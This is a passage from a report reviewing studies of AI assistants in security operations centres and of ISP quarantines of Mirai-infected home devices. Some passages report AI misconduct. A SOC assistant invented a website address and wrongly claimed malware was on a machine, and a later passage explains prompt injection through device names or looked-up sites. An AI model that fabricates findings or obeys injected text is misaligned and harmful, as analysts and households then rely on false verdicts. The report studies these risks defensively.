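The direction of each switch also matters. In the earlier cost example, missing a compromise cost 80 and quarantining a harmless household cost 20. If all 12 justified switches spared harmless households from quarantine, they saved 240. If all six unjustified switches dismissed real infections, they cost 480. The advice would then have raised accuracy but added a net cost of 240, so an operator should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

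An abuse desk could easily record analysts' first verdicts, but it seldom learns which ones were right, so it would have to use alerts with known answers to measure reliance.

### Displays that explain the advice

Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person judged whether 16 simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, seeing four alerts with each kind of explanation. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers.

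One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave the AI's reasons in two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual display, stated what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The hybrid display showed the confidence bar and let people click to read the written reasons.

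| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Mean time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Verdicts changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual displays both led to significantly more correct verdicts than the bar or the written reasons alone. The hybrid's success is surprising because it contained only those two elements. Perhaps people thought harder about reasons they had chosen to open. With only 96 verdicts per display, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

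Everyone in the experiment was given an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the displays is better than none. Two of the measures also have misleading names. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the AI, so a high score is good only if the AI is trustworthy. The paper also calls the hybrid's changed verdicts "justified", although its definition counts every change, including those from right to wrong.

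Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons without questioning them, while professionals preferred explanations they could inspect or adjust. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two groups. New abuse-desk staff might be as easily persuaded as the novices, so showing them fluent written explanations by default is risky.

A second experiment did include people who received no explanation. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check an AI detector's verdicts on 20 alerts about drones. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not describe them as security analysts. The detector was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and its stated confidence was a poor indicator of which verdicts were correct.

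One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard of charts showing, for example, which measurements most influenced the verdict. The third could ask questions in ordinary language to a Llama 3.1 language model, which answered using the same analyses behind the charts.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final verdicts | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final verdicts that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
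| Wrong first verdicts corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first verdicts kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Over-reliance, which is 100% minus the last row, rose from 43% without an explanation to 71% with the dashboard and 89% with the conversation. People rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 compared with 3.90), but their verdicts were no more accurate.

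Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy compared with no explanation. But anyone who always agreed with the detector would have scored 70%, so much of the improvement could have come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. With a home detector whose alerts are mostly false, the same habit would lead people to accept many false alarms.

The difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the overall effect, because the reported tests compared all three groups at once. Each person also received only six wrong verdicts, and the last row counts only those where the person's first answer was right. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how useful people say it is.

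### Matching confidence to the cost of a mistake

A confidence score can mislead an analyst even when it is accurate. A 30% chance of infection sounds like a reason to close the alert, but with the costs used earlier, quarantine is better than doing nothing at any probability above 20%. The general formula for this threshold is:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

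In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing analysts a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based on a probability threshold. They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. They tested the idea only in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of analysts.

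The simulation used two detection models on UNSW-NB15, a public network traffic dataset. In the baseline, the simulated analyst escalated alerts whose probability was at least 50%. A second rule, meant to represent people who act only on high confidence, used uncalibrated probabilities and a 70% threshold. The proposed display used calibrated probabilities and the 9% threshold.

| Model and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
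|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression, proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest, proposed | 77 | 18,007 |

These results show what would happen if everyone obeyed a much lower threshold, but not whether a display would get people to obey it. The proposal also includes a safety rule to escalate any alert with high uncertainty, which the paper defines as a probability between 45% and 55%. That rule had no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates all those alerts.

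The trade-off would also be worse in homes. With the random forest, the proposed rule avoided more than four misses for each extra false alarm, which was possible only because the data contained so many attacks. Where 0.15% of homes are infected, most of the extra alerts would probably be false.

An abuse desk could still use the formula to show staff "30% likely to be infected; quarantine is worthwhile above 20%" instead of a bar that looks reassuringly short. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 students and practitioners that would test whether this kind of display improves decisions.

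### What analysts ask language models to do

In practice, analysts have mostly used language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, for smaller tasks than reaching a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% asked it to explain, analyse or write computer commands, 22% to write or edit text, and 11% to help with code. Typical requests were to explain an unfamiliar command or improve the wording of an incident description.

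One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly. Most conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the decisions for themselves. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) goes further and takes their study as a sign that language models are most valuable as an aid to analysts' own reasoning. But GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules forbade analysts to give it confidential data, so they had little opportunity to ask it to judge a whole case. The study is good evidence of how analysts use a chatbot that has no access to their alerts, but it didn't score the chatbot's answers for correctness.

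Abuse-desk staff rarely see commands from a customer's device, so the most common use at eSentire would matter less to them. Help with writing, including drafting messages to householders, is more relevant.

AI writing help can also introduce errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kramer and colleagues that compared ways of writing incident summaries, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Analysts who wrote summaries with the AI had less work, and their summaries were more readable and consistent.

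Repeated summarising can lose details. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an agent that splits long results into pieces, summarises the first, and uses that summary when it processes the next. This keeps the material short enough for the model, but a detail omitted from the first summary may be missing from every later step. An analyst who reads only the final summary would have no sign that the detail was missing.

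### Faster labelling of threat reports

*Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) measured the time savings from AI advice more directly. Security companies publish reports that list the internet addresses, websites and files used in attacks. Someone has to separate these from harmless ones in the same reports, such as a link to GitHub. The researchers built a tool that uses ordinary search rules to find the candidates and GPT-4o to label each as malicious or not, with a reason. Analysts see the labels as red or green highlights and can overrule them.

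Five doctoral students in cybersecurity acted as junior analysts. They labelled 25 reports without seeing the AI's labels and another 25 with the AI's labels visible. Two students worked on each report. With the AI, they spent an average of 43% less time per report and labelled more accurately.

The accuracy of the estimated time saving depends on how well the two sets of reports match. The researchers balanced them for length and for the number and type of candidates, but the second set could still have been easier, and the students had already practiced by then.

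Over-reliance on the AI could also have made the students look more accurate than they were, because a senior analyst reviewed a report only if the students and the AI disagreed about something in it. Such reviews covered 15 of the 25 reports in the unaided set and 9 of the 25 in the assisted set. If two students in the assisted set both accepted the same wrong label from the AI, there would have been no disagreement to review, and the mistake would have entered the answer key as correct. Collecting first verdicts on the assisted reports, and having a senior analyst review all of them, would have shown whether this happened.

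For a provider, the closest equivalent would be an AI that suggests labels for entries in an abuse feed or for notes in old cases. The 43% figure would not apply to investigations, because the students had all the permitted evidence in one document and were told not to look anything up.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

The most detailed account of an assistant that investigates alerts comes from a large American university. Two researchers on Banstola and colleagues' project worked as analysts in the university's SOC during about 14 months of fieldwork and built a tool called the Companion. Other analysts used it on real alerts for the last four months, starting on 29 April 2026. Most of the SOC's staff were students, and managers let only the more experienced ones use the Companion. The researchers studied 108 tickets, the records analysts write to close each case. Six analysts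 used the Companion on these tickets, and three of those analysts accounted for 100 of the tickets.

When an analyst enters a ticket number, the Companion does the lookups a person would do. It checks the outside address with reputation services, searches the logs for the university machine that contacted it, identifies that machine and finds its registered owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can use only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it can't block traffic or close a ticket. The language model, usually GLM-4.7-Flash, ran on a computer inside the SOC, which kept names and internal addresses within the university's network.

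At first the Companion presented its lookup results as text. Analysts ran only three tickets through it in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the tool capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. In the last four weeks, the analysts used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

The researchers conclude that adoption depended on how easily analysts could verify the results. This is plausible, since the language model could invent a sentence about a reputation service but couldn't produce the screenshot. But analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the feature also saved them a chore, and a screenshot in the final report doesn't prove that anyone examined it.

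Analysts could also edit the Companion's instructions, including the order of the lookups, when to drop a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. The researchers measured how much of the Companion's wording remained in the final report. The median was 98% when analysts wrote their own instructions and 70% with the original ones. Some of the difference could be due to layout, or to keener analysts being more likely to write their own instructions. Analysts could also write instructions that make the drafts match what they already believe, which would increase reuse without improving the verdicts.

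### Why reuse does not show that the Companion was right

Analysts reused the Companion's text in whole or in part on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They agreed with its verdict on only 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). The 91% includes some drafts that analysts rewrote heavily.

Many of the changed verdicts show how local knowledge can help. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same service for making a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a service looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

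The researchers think the worry that analysts will trust AI too much is eased by their observations that analysts changed verdicts and caught some errors. This is less reassuring because analysts made 34 of the 36 changed verdicts less serious and only two more serious. They also accepted all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but the same pattern would appear if analysts overlooked attacks the Companion had missed. Because the analysts read the Companion's drafts before deciding, their agreement is not an independent check.

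The known errors were persuasive. In one case, an alert cited a piece of malware as background, and the Companion wrongly reported that it was on the university machine. In another, the Companion invented a website address that matched the pattern in the alert. The analyst found this out only by asking where the address came from.

The time savings are similarly uncertain. The researchers estimate that the Companion cut the time per ticket by 30% to 50% for its three heaviest users.

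| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate of time by hand | Own estimate of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new type | 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

Nobody timed the tickets that analysts handled by hand, so the comparison is between a measured time and a guess. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked easy ones. A5's answers don't fit together well, because a tool can't save 10 minutes on a routine ticket that takes 8. A fair test would assign tickets at random to the Companion or to manual work and time both.

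A provider could copy some of this design because it has records of which customer had an IP address, and it could capture the abuse-feed entry and earlier notices as evidence. But the university could usually trace an IP address to a registered device and its owner. Even so, the Companion's lookups found nothing on 12 tickets, and analysts had to fill in details such as the device or user themselves. Such gaps would be much more common and harder to fill for alerts about homes.

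### Agents that close alerts alone

Some vendors now sell AI that they say can investigate and close alerts without an analyst. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who studied 892 security forum posts about AI tools, point out that there is little evidence of how such products work in practice.

*CORTEX*, from September 2025, tested a team of AI agents on alerts from company SOCs. One agent decides which kinds of investigation an alert needs, others query the company's systems, and a final agent combines their findings. If any investigation finds grounds to escalate, the whole alert goes to a person. The paper does not name the language model behind the agents.

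| | One model, alert only | One model with tools | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

The team did best, but it isn't clear that it can safely run unsupervised. Sensitivity matters most for an agent that closes alerts, because nobody will see the attacks it dismisses, but the paper doesn't report sensitivity. An F1 score of 0.78 could mean that sensitivity and precision were both 78%, in which case the agents would have mistakenly closed 22% of the alerts that needed action.

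The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a share of the alerts that the system judged to need no action. Read literally, 14.2% would mean that about one in seven closed alerts should have stayed open. If the paper instead used the usual definition, the agents escalated 14.2% of harmless alerts, which wastes time but misses no threats. An operator would need to know which definition applies before using the result. The operator should also test a current model, since newer models would probably do better.

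The university's Companion is a more recent example, although it never closed a ticket itself. If the SOC had let it close only the alerts it called harmless, the Companion would have closed 38 of 108 tickets between April and July 2026, when it mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash. Analysts agreed with all 38 verdicts. Even if an independent review confirmed them, 38 verdicts without an error would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. The SOC would need a much larger sample before letting the Companion close alerts alone.

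If a provider closed an alert by mistake, a later report would sometimes reveal the error. For example, if an agent wrongly dismissed a report about a camera infected with Mirai, the camera would probably keep scanning, and the abuse feed might list it again the next day. But a television box that quietly relays proxy traffic might never produce a second report. An agent could therefore start with the kinds of alerts that would recur if it were wrong, as long as it doesn't automatically dismiss the repeats too.

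### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards against over-reliance deal with different mistakes, so an operator may need several of them.

| Safeguard | Mistake it can prevent | Mistake it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Adopting the AI's verdict without forming one's own | The analyst and the AI are wrong in the same way |
| Evidence for and against | Accepting a one-sided argument | A good objection turns the analyst against correct advice |
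| Checkable sources | Believing an invented fact | The AI draws a wrong conclusion from real facts |
| Limits on what the agent may change | The AI acts before a person has looked | The analyst approves a wrong verdict |

Having analysts record a verdict before they see the AI's also produces the data for measuring reliance, but it can cancel the time saving if they have to do a full investigation first. It is better for the assistant to gather the evidence and hide its verdict until the analyst has recorded one. This keeps most of the saving, because gathering evidence takes much longer than judging it. A busy abuse desk could require this for every proposed quarantine and for a random sample of other alerts. Analysts may still defer to the assistant once they see its verdict, since participants in the drone experiment also gave a first answer and many still abandoned correct ones.

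Srinivasan and Thomason tested arguments for and against an AI's advice with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. No security staff took part. Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

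The researchers then adapted the explanation to each person's trust in the AI, showing people with high trust reasons why it might be wrong and people with low trust reasons in its favour. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause before answering reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

An abuse desk would struggle to copy this method exactly. Participants had to report their trust after every problem because the researchers couldn't predict it well enough from behaviour. Participants could also base that trust on the correct answers, which abuse-desk staff seldom get. The desk could instead have the assistant show the reasons for and against infection every time. For the camera that contacted 400 unfamiliar addresses, the assistant would list the unanswered probes as evidence of infection, and the clean reputation check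 and the owner's unknown settings as reasons to doubt it. Whether this works as well as the adaptive version is untested.

**Checkable sources** work best when the analyst can confirm a claim without repeating the lookup, as with the Companion's screenshots. They would have exposed the invented website address, which no lookup had returned, but would not have prevented the malware mistake, because the malware was real and only its connection to the machine was false. Each claim in a report should therefore link to evidence about the specific device. For a home, that evidence might be a honeypot record with the time of the probe and the internet provider's record of who had the IP address then.

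**Limits on what the agent may change** matter most when its errors would affect customers. A read-only assistant can waste an analyst's time or suggest the wrong verdict, but it can't disconnect a household. A provider could let an agent look up feed entries and past cases but require a person or a separate, tested rule to restrict a connection. A colleague should also review changes to a shared assistant's instructions, because if one employee tells it to skip a check, it may skip that check for everyone.

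Attackers can also put text in the data that an assistant reads, such as a device's name or a website it looks up. The assistant may mistake that text for an instruction or a trustworthy explanation. This problem is called prompt injection, and *CORTEX* lists it as one of its weaknesses. Read-only tools limit the damage, but the text can still influence the verdict. The assistant should therefore show the analyst the original text and its source, and a statement that an outsider could have written should never be enough to close an alert.

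## Quarantining a connection, notifying the customer and restoring service

A provider with good reason to think that a home device is infected has to decide what to do to the customer's connection and when to restore it. The best evidence comes from the European provider that Çetin and colleagues studied, because it quarantined some customers, only emailed others and left a third group alone for two weeks.

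### From an abuse report to a quarantine

The provider put home broadband customers into its walled garden when their IP address appeared on Shadowserver's daily list. Any attempt to browse the web then led to a page with an explanation of the infection, advice on removing it and a form for restoring the connection. The provider could not name the infected device on this page or in the accompanying email.

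Business customers, mobile customers and customers of the provider's cheaper brand got neither a quarantine nor a notice for infected IoT devices.

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers under the same procedure, mostly for infected computers. The provider quarantined 59% of the infected customers in one Shadowserver report and 22% of those in another. Some of the others had business or mobile subscriptions, the walled garden was sometimes down for maintenance, and the provider quarantined nobody at weekends.

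Staff also left some victims of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) online instead of quarantining them, because these customers already knew about the infection and might need the internet to recover their files. This is a rare case where staff used their judgement before a quarantine instead of after it.

Incomplete feeds leave a larger gap. Shadowserver's feed listed only about a tenth as many addresses a day as the darknet picked up. It also included only 281 of the 512 infected addresses that the researchers' honeypots recorded in the provider's networks over the whole Mirai study. Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012) cite a similar result for computers in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*. Dutch providers said they notified every customer they knew to be infected, but they reached only about 10% of infected customers because their lists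 were incomplete.

### Three ways out of quarantine

Self-release is the quickest way out of quarantine. The customer fills in the form, describes the repair, and gets the connection back immediately. This option is unavailable after two quarantines within 30 days, so that customers can't keep releasing themselves without fixing anything.

Customers can also ask staff to release them from quarantine through the form, by email or by calling the help desk. Staff may first want evidence, such as an antivirus log or a description of what the customer did. If the customer does neither, the connection comes back automatically after 30 days.

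| Route | What the provider learns | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Self-release | The customer's description of the repair | Whether the customer did anything |
| Staff release | Answers to questions, and sometimes a log or a technician's report | Usually, whether the customer repaired the right device |
| Automatic release | Nothing | Whether anyone saw the notice |

An antivirus log from a laptop is reasonable evidence that the laptop is clean, but it contains no information about whether a camera is. The abuse feed can't show this before release either, because a quarantined camera can't reach the honeypots that would report it. Staff have to restore the connection and wait to see whether the address reappears in the feed.

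A provider could get better evidence by watching traffic inside the walled garden. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, 2012) suggests placing an intrusion detection system there to confirm the type of malware. The same system could warn staff if a device was still scanning before they released the customer. If the owner had restarted a camera without changing its default password, the camera would look clean to the system in quarantine but could catch Mirai again soon after release.

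### The randomised experiment

Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers with new Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, sent 40 only an email, and did nothing about the other 43 for 14 days. If a customer in the first two groups appeared in the feed again during that time, the provider repeated the treatment.

The researchers counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the feed, the honeypots or the darknet for another 21 days.

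| | Quarantine | Email only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Clean after 5 days | 88% | 55% | 60% |
| Clean after 14 days | 92% | 77% | 74% |
| Median infection time | 26 hours | 74 hours | 66 hours |

After 14 days, the share of clean customers was 18 percentage points higher with quarantine than with no notice. The provider therefore had to quarantine about six customers (1/0.18 = 5.6) for each additional cleanup. Out of every 100 quarantined customers, about 74 would have recovered anyway, 18 recovered because of the quarantine, and 8 were still infected.

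The benefit was larger early on, with a gap of 28 percentage points after five days, or one additional cleanup for every three or four customers quarantined. Quarantine also immediately stops most attack traffic, even if nobody repairs the device. The cleanup rates don't include that benefit, which may matter more to the websites under attack.

The groups were small, so the estimate of six quarantines per additional cleanup is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 37 of 40 quarantined customers and 32 of 43 who received no notice. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 34 percentage points, so one additional cleanup could take anywhere from three quarantines to more than fifty. The difference in recovery speed between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

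The median times also call for caution. A device in quarantine can't reach the researchers' sensors, so its last sighting may come well before its repair. The researchers recorded how long each customer spent in quarantine, but they don't explain how they adjusted the infection times for that time.

The experiment was too small to establish that email has no effect, though its result is often summarised that way. The true effect on cleanup could plausibly be anything from 15 points worse than no notice to 21 points better. Still, there is good reason to expect little from email. Of the 16 email-only customers interviewed, 8 remembered receiving the message and 6 remembered reading it. Of the 60 quarantined customers interviewed, 58 remembered the notice and 54 had read it.

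The quarantined group in the experiment saw a rewritten notice with numbered steps and less jargon. Before the experiment, the provider quarantined 97 other customers using its old notice, and 88% of them were clean after 14 days. The difference between this rate and the experimental group's 92% was not significant, and the two groups also received their notices in different months.

### Why most customers recovered without a notice

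The untreated group's 74% recovery rate also held at the provider's cheaper brand, where the same share of 61 infected customers recovered without a notice. The rate was lower among 62 business customers, at 58% according to the results table and 55% according to the text.

Infections often end without treatment, largely because Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so unplugging a device or losing power removes it. About 37% of the infections in the untreated group showed up only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. Businesses probably restart their devices less often, and their median infection lasted 198 hours.

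But a restart doesn't change the default password, so it doesn't explain why the infections didn't return. In laboratory tests, Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices and reconnected them to the internet. Six were reinfected with Mirai, in average times ranging from under 2 minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage drive. The seventh, a camera, was not reinfected because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

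Real customers did much better. Only 5 of the 97 who had received the old notice (5%) reappeared in the infection data over the next five months. Counting only the roughly 85 who had recovered, the rate is nearer 6%. No untreated group was followed for as long, so the low rate can't be attributed to quarantine.

Some of these customers probably did more than restart a device. About 40% of quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected something, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Others may have reset their routers, which on some models closes the openings that Mirai uses. Neither disconnecting devices nor resetting routers explains why most of the untreated customers also stayed out of the data for at least three weeks, which the researchers call a mystery.

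Some devices may not have been clean. The researchers identified Mirai on the darknet by its unusual sequence numbers, so they could have missed a device that had since been infected with different malware. They consider this unlikely to explain much, because Mirai itself remained active, but they can't rule it out. A device could also disappear from the data because its owner had switched it off or taken it to another network. A provider should therefore record a device that disappears as "not seen again" instead of "clean".

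The 5% figure may also be out of date. In October 2025, Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told Krebs on Security (2025) that cleaned devices generally get compromised again within minutes of being plugged back in. His remark fits the laboratory tests much better than the customer data.

Devices are probably less likely to recover without the customer being notified if the malware survives a restart, as with software that a manufacturer installed in a television box before selling it. Quarantine could therefore fix more of these infections, but the householder may have no remedy except to stop using the box. The experiment's figures are for Mirai and shouldn't be applied to these infections.

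Even for Mirai, the effect on the whole network depends heavily on how many infected devices the feed lists. If 1,000 customers are infected and the feed lists 100 of them, quarantining all 100 produces about 18 additional cleanups. A quarantine that cleaned up every listed device would produce 26, while doubling the feed's coverage would produce 36 with the existing quarantine. Coverage improves somewhat over time, since a device that the feed misses today may appear tomorrow.

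### Who left quarantine still infected

*Let Me Out!* compares the release routes using a much larger sample of 1,208 customers. Of these, 275 had Mirai and most of the others had infected computers. The researchers counted customers as still infected if the feed reported the same infection within 30 days of their release.

| First quarantine | Self-release | Staff release | Automatic release |
|---|---|---|---|
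| Customers | 805 | 361 | 42 |
| Cleaned up | 575 (71%) | 270 (75%) | 36 (86%) |
| Still infected | 230 (29%) | 91 (25%) | 6 (14%) |
| Median time cut off, if clean and not seen again | 11 hours | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Median time cut off, if still infected | 10 hours | 7 hours | 30 days |

In total, 327 customers (27%) went back online still infected. Staff release did only slightly better than self-release, and it took longer for customers who cleaned up. The small difference may understate what staff contributed, because customers chose their own route and those who asked for help may have had harder infections. The researchers suggest that wider use of self-release could save money. A provider could measure what its staff add by randomly assigning some customers to each route.

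The high rate for automatic release is surprising because these customers never contacted the provider about their release. The researchers suggest that automatic cleanup tools may have removed some infections. Some customers may also have been away or have stopped using the device.

The gap in cleanup rates between staff release and self-release was wider at the second quarantine. Of the customers whom staff released, 63% had cleaned up, compared with 48% of those who released themselves. Self-releasing customers who remained infected had spent a median of less than four hours in quarantine, about half as long as those who cleaned up. Some had apparently learned how to leave quarantine without repairing anything. It is therefore sensible for the abuse desk to call customers who release themselves very quickly from a second quarantine.

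Staff released some customers from quarantine while they were still infected. The tool these customers needed was not always on a site they were permitted to visit during quarantine, so staff restored the connection to let them download it. Staff also held off on a second quarantine while the customer worked on the problem.

For Mirai infections, staff asked customers which devices were on their home network and tried to work out which one was infected. They did not always identify the right one. After contacting the provider, one customer disconnected a camera, but the infected device was a video recorder, and the customer ended up in quarantine again.

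The provider's own technicians could supply better evidence because they visited the home and told the abuse desk what they had done. But in a few cases, a technician found no infection and told the customer to report a false positive, which kept the customer offline for longer. The technician may have been right or may have missed the infected device. Neither study measured how many quarantines affected households with no infection.

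Most quarantines ended within a day, but a quarter lasted more than three days and 57 lasted the full 30 days. Three customers were each quarantined seven times in six months. In interviews for the Mirai study, some customers asked for a way to reach abuse staff on evenings and weekends, because customers who could no longer release themselves had to wait for office hours.

### Less disruptive ways to act

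Full quarantine, which Livingood calls a "strict" walled garden, is the harshest of four actions a provider can take. A "leaky" walled garden blocks only traffic considered malicious. The provider can also block a single device or just send the customer an email.

| Action | Effect on an infected device | What an innocent household loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quarantine | Stops nearly all attacks | Almost everything online | A mistake does the most harm |
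| Partial blocking | Stops traffic to known malicious addresses | Usually little | Misses unknown addresses, and the customer may not notice |
| Blocking one device | Stops that device | The use of one device | The provider must identify the device and control the router |
| Email only | None unless the customer acts | A little time and some worry | Many customers never read it |

The randomised experiment tested only full quarantine and email. How many additional cleanups the two intermediate actions would produce is unknown.

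The harm from a full quarantine varies a great deal between households. Someone with a working mobile phone may hardly mind a few hours offline. In *Let Me Out!*, about 10% of customers complained about the disruption, including people who ran shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic on home subscriptions. Card terminals stopped working, and two owners said they had to close until the connection came back. *Let Me Out!* suggests moving such customers to a business subscription at a similar price, which would take them out of the quarantine system. That would keep the businesses online, but their devices would stay infected unless the provider dealt with the infections another way.

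People who depend on the connection for care or safety could suffer much worse harm. Livingood warns that a quarantine can interrupt an internet phone call or prevent the customer from receiving one. The walled-garden guidance from M3AAWG (2007, updated 2015), an industry group that works against online abuse, requires providers to keep internet phone service working and to let customers leave the walled garden, at least temporarily, to reach emergency services online.

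The guidance doesn't mention medical alarms or health monitors. These devices have no web browser, so nobody can use them to read the notice or press the release button. A relative might learn about the quarantine only after the alarm has failed. Allowing phone calls may not keep every alarm working, since some send data to a monitoring centre instead.

Providers usually don't know which homes have these devices. They could let customers register them in advance, and require a member of staff to check the account and phone the household before a full quarantine. If nobody answers, partial blocking is the safer choice. This check uses information that traffic detectors don't have, so it is probably a better use of staff time than reviewing a clear report of Mirai scanning again.

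Livingood notes that phone calls are expensive, that customers may mistake them for telemarketing, and that the person who answers may not understand the problem.

Blocking only the infected device would avoid most of the harm, but it is hard to do. In a January post to a network operators' mailing list, *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, Smith (2026) asked other members to help small providers stop traffic from infected customers. Jon Lewis, an engineer at the provider Blue Stream Fiber, replied that he had logged in to an infected customer's router and found the device's internal address and hardware number. He traced the number to a Chinese company he had never heard of, so he still didn't know what the device was.

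Lewis could have blocked it at the router, but then someone would have had to help the customer find whatever had stopped working, and there might have been no way to clean it. He thought getting customers' equipment cleaned was a "non-starter" that could easily become a full-time job.

Lewis's company was also testing partial blocking, using a list of known control servers from the anti-abuse organisation Spamhaus to cut infected devices off from their operators. He found the list helpful but not a complete solution.

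### Why providers hesitate

A quarantine costs the provider money, while much of the benefit goes to the websites that the infected devices would have attacked. The 1,208 customers in *Let Me Out!* generated 1,575 release forms, 2,027 emails and 966 help-desk conversations in about six months, or nearly four contacts per customer. About 27% asked for more help. Hofmeyr and colleagues cite one medium-sized provider that spent 1% to 2% of its revenue on support calls about security.

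Providers also worry about losing customers. About 3% of the quarantined customers threatened to cancel, though the researchers don't know how many did. A provider that introduces quarantine alone risks losing annoyed customers to a competitor that leaves infected devices online. If all providers introduced it together, customers would have less reason to switch.

Email is cheaper than quarantine partly because customers ignore it. In the Mirai experiment, 3 of the 40 email-only customers contacted the help desk, compared with 21 of the 40 in quarantine. Judging the two methods only by support costs would favor email, which had no demonstrated benefit.

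Some providers can't quarantine connections. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 27 providers in Japan, where a law protecting the secrecy of communications prohibits walled gardens. Changing IP addresses and missing logs often prevented these providers from working out which customer had an infected device. They mostly sent notices to email accounts that they had created for customers and that customers rarely checked. The subscriber was sometimes a landlord or parent who didn't own the device.

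The most common internal obstacles were a shortage of skilled staff and difficulty persuading executives, each chosen by 44% of the providers. One large provider said reducing spam had clearly saved money, but it couldn't make the same case for IoT security. None of the 27 providers wanted to pass the cost on to customers.

The largest botnets have since given providers a more selfish reason to act. Krebs on Security reported that 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic in an October 2025 attack by the Aisuru botnet were American internet providers. So much traffic left some networks that service began to slow for customers with no infected devices. Charter responded that it monitored outgoing attacks and offered customers security software. Comcast said its network was "not experiencing impacts".

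Lewis's main worry was his company's reputation. Other companies block addresses that send malicious traffic, and his customers then call to ask why they can't check their email. This blocking harms the provider directly, unlike the damage to a distant website.

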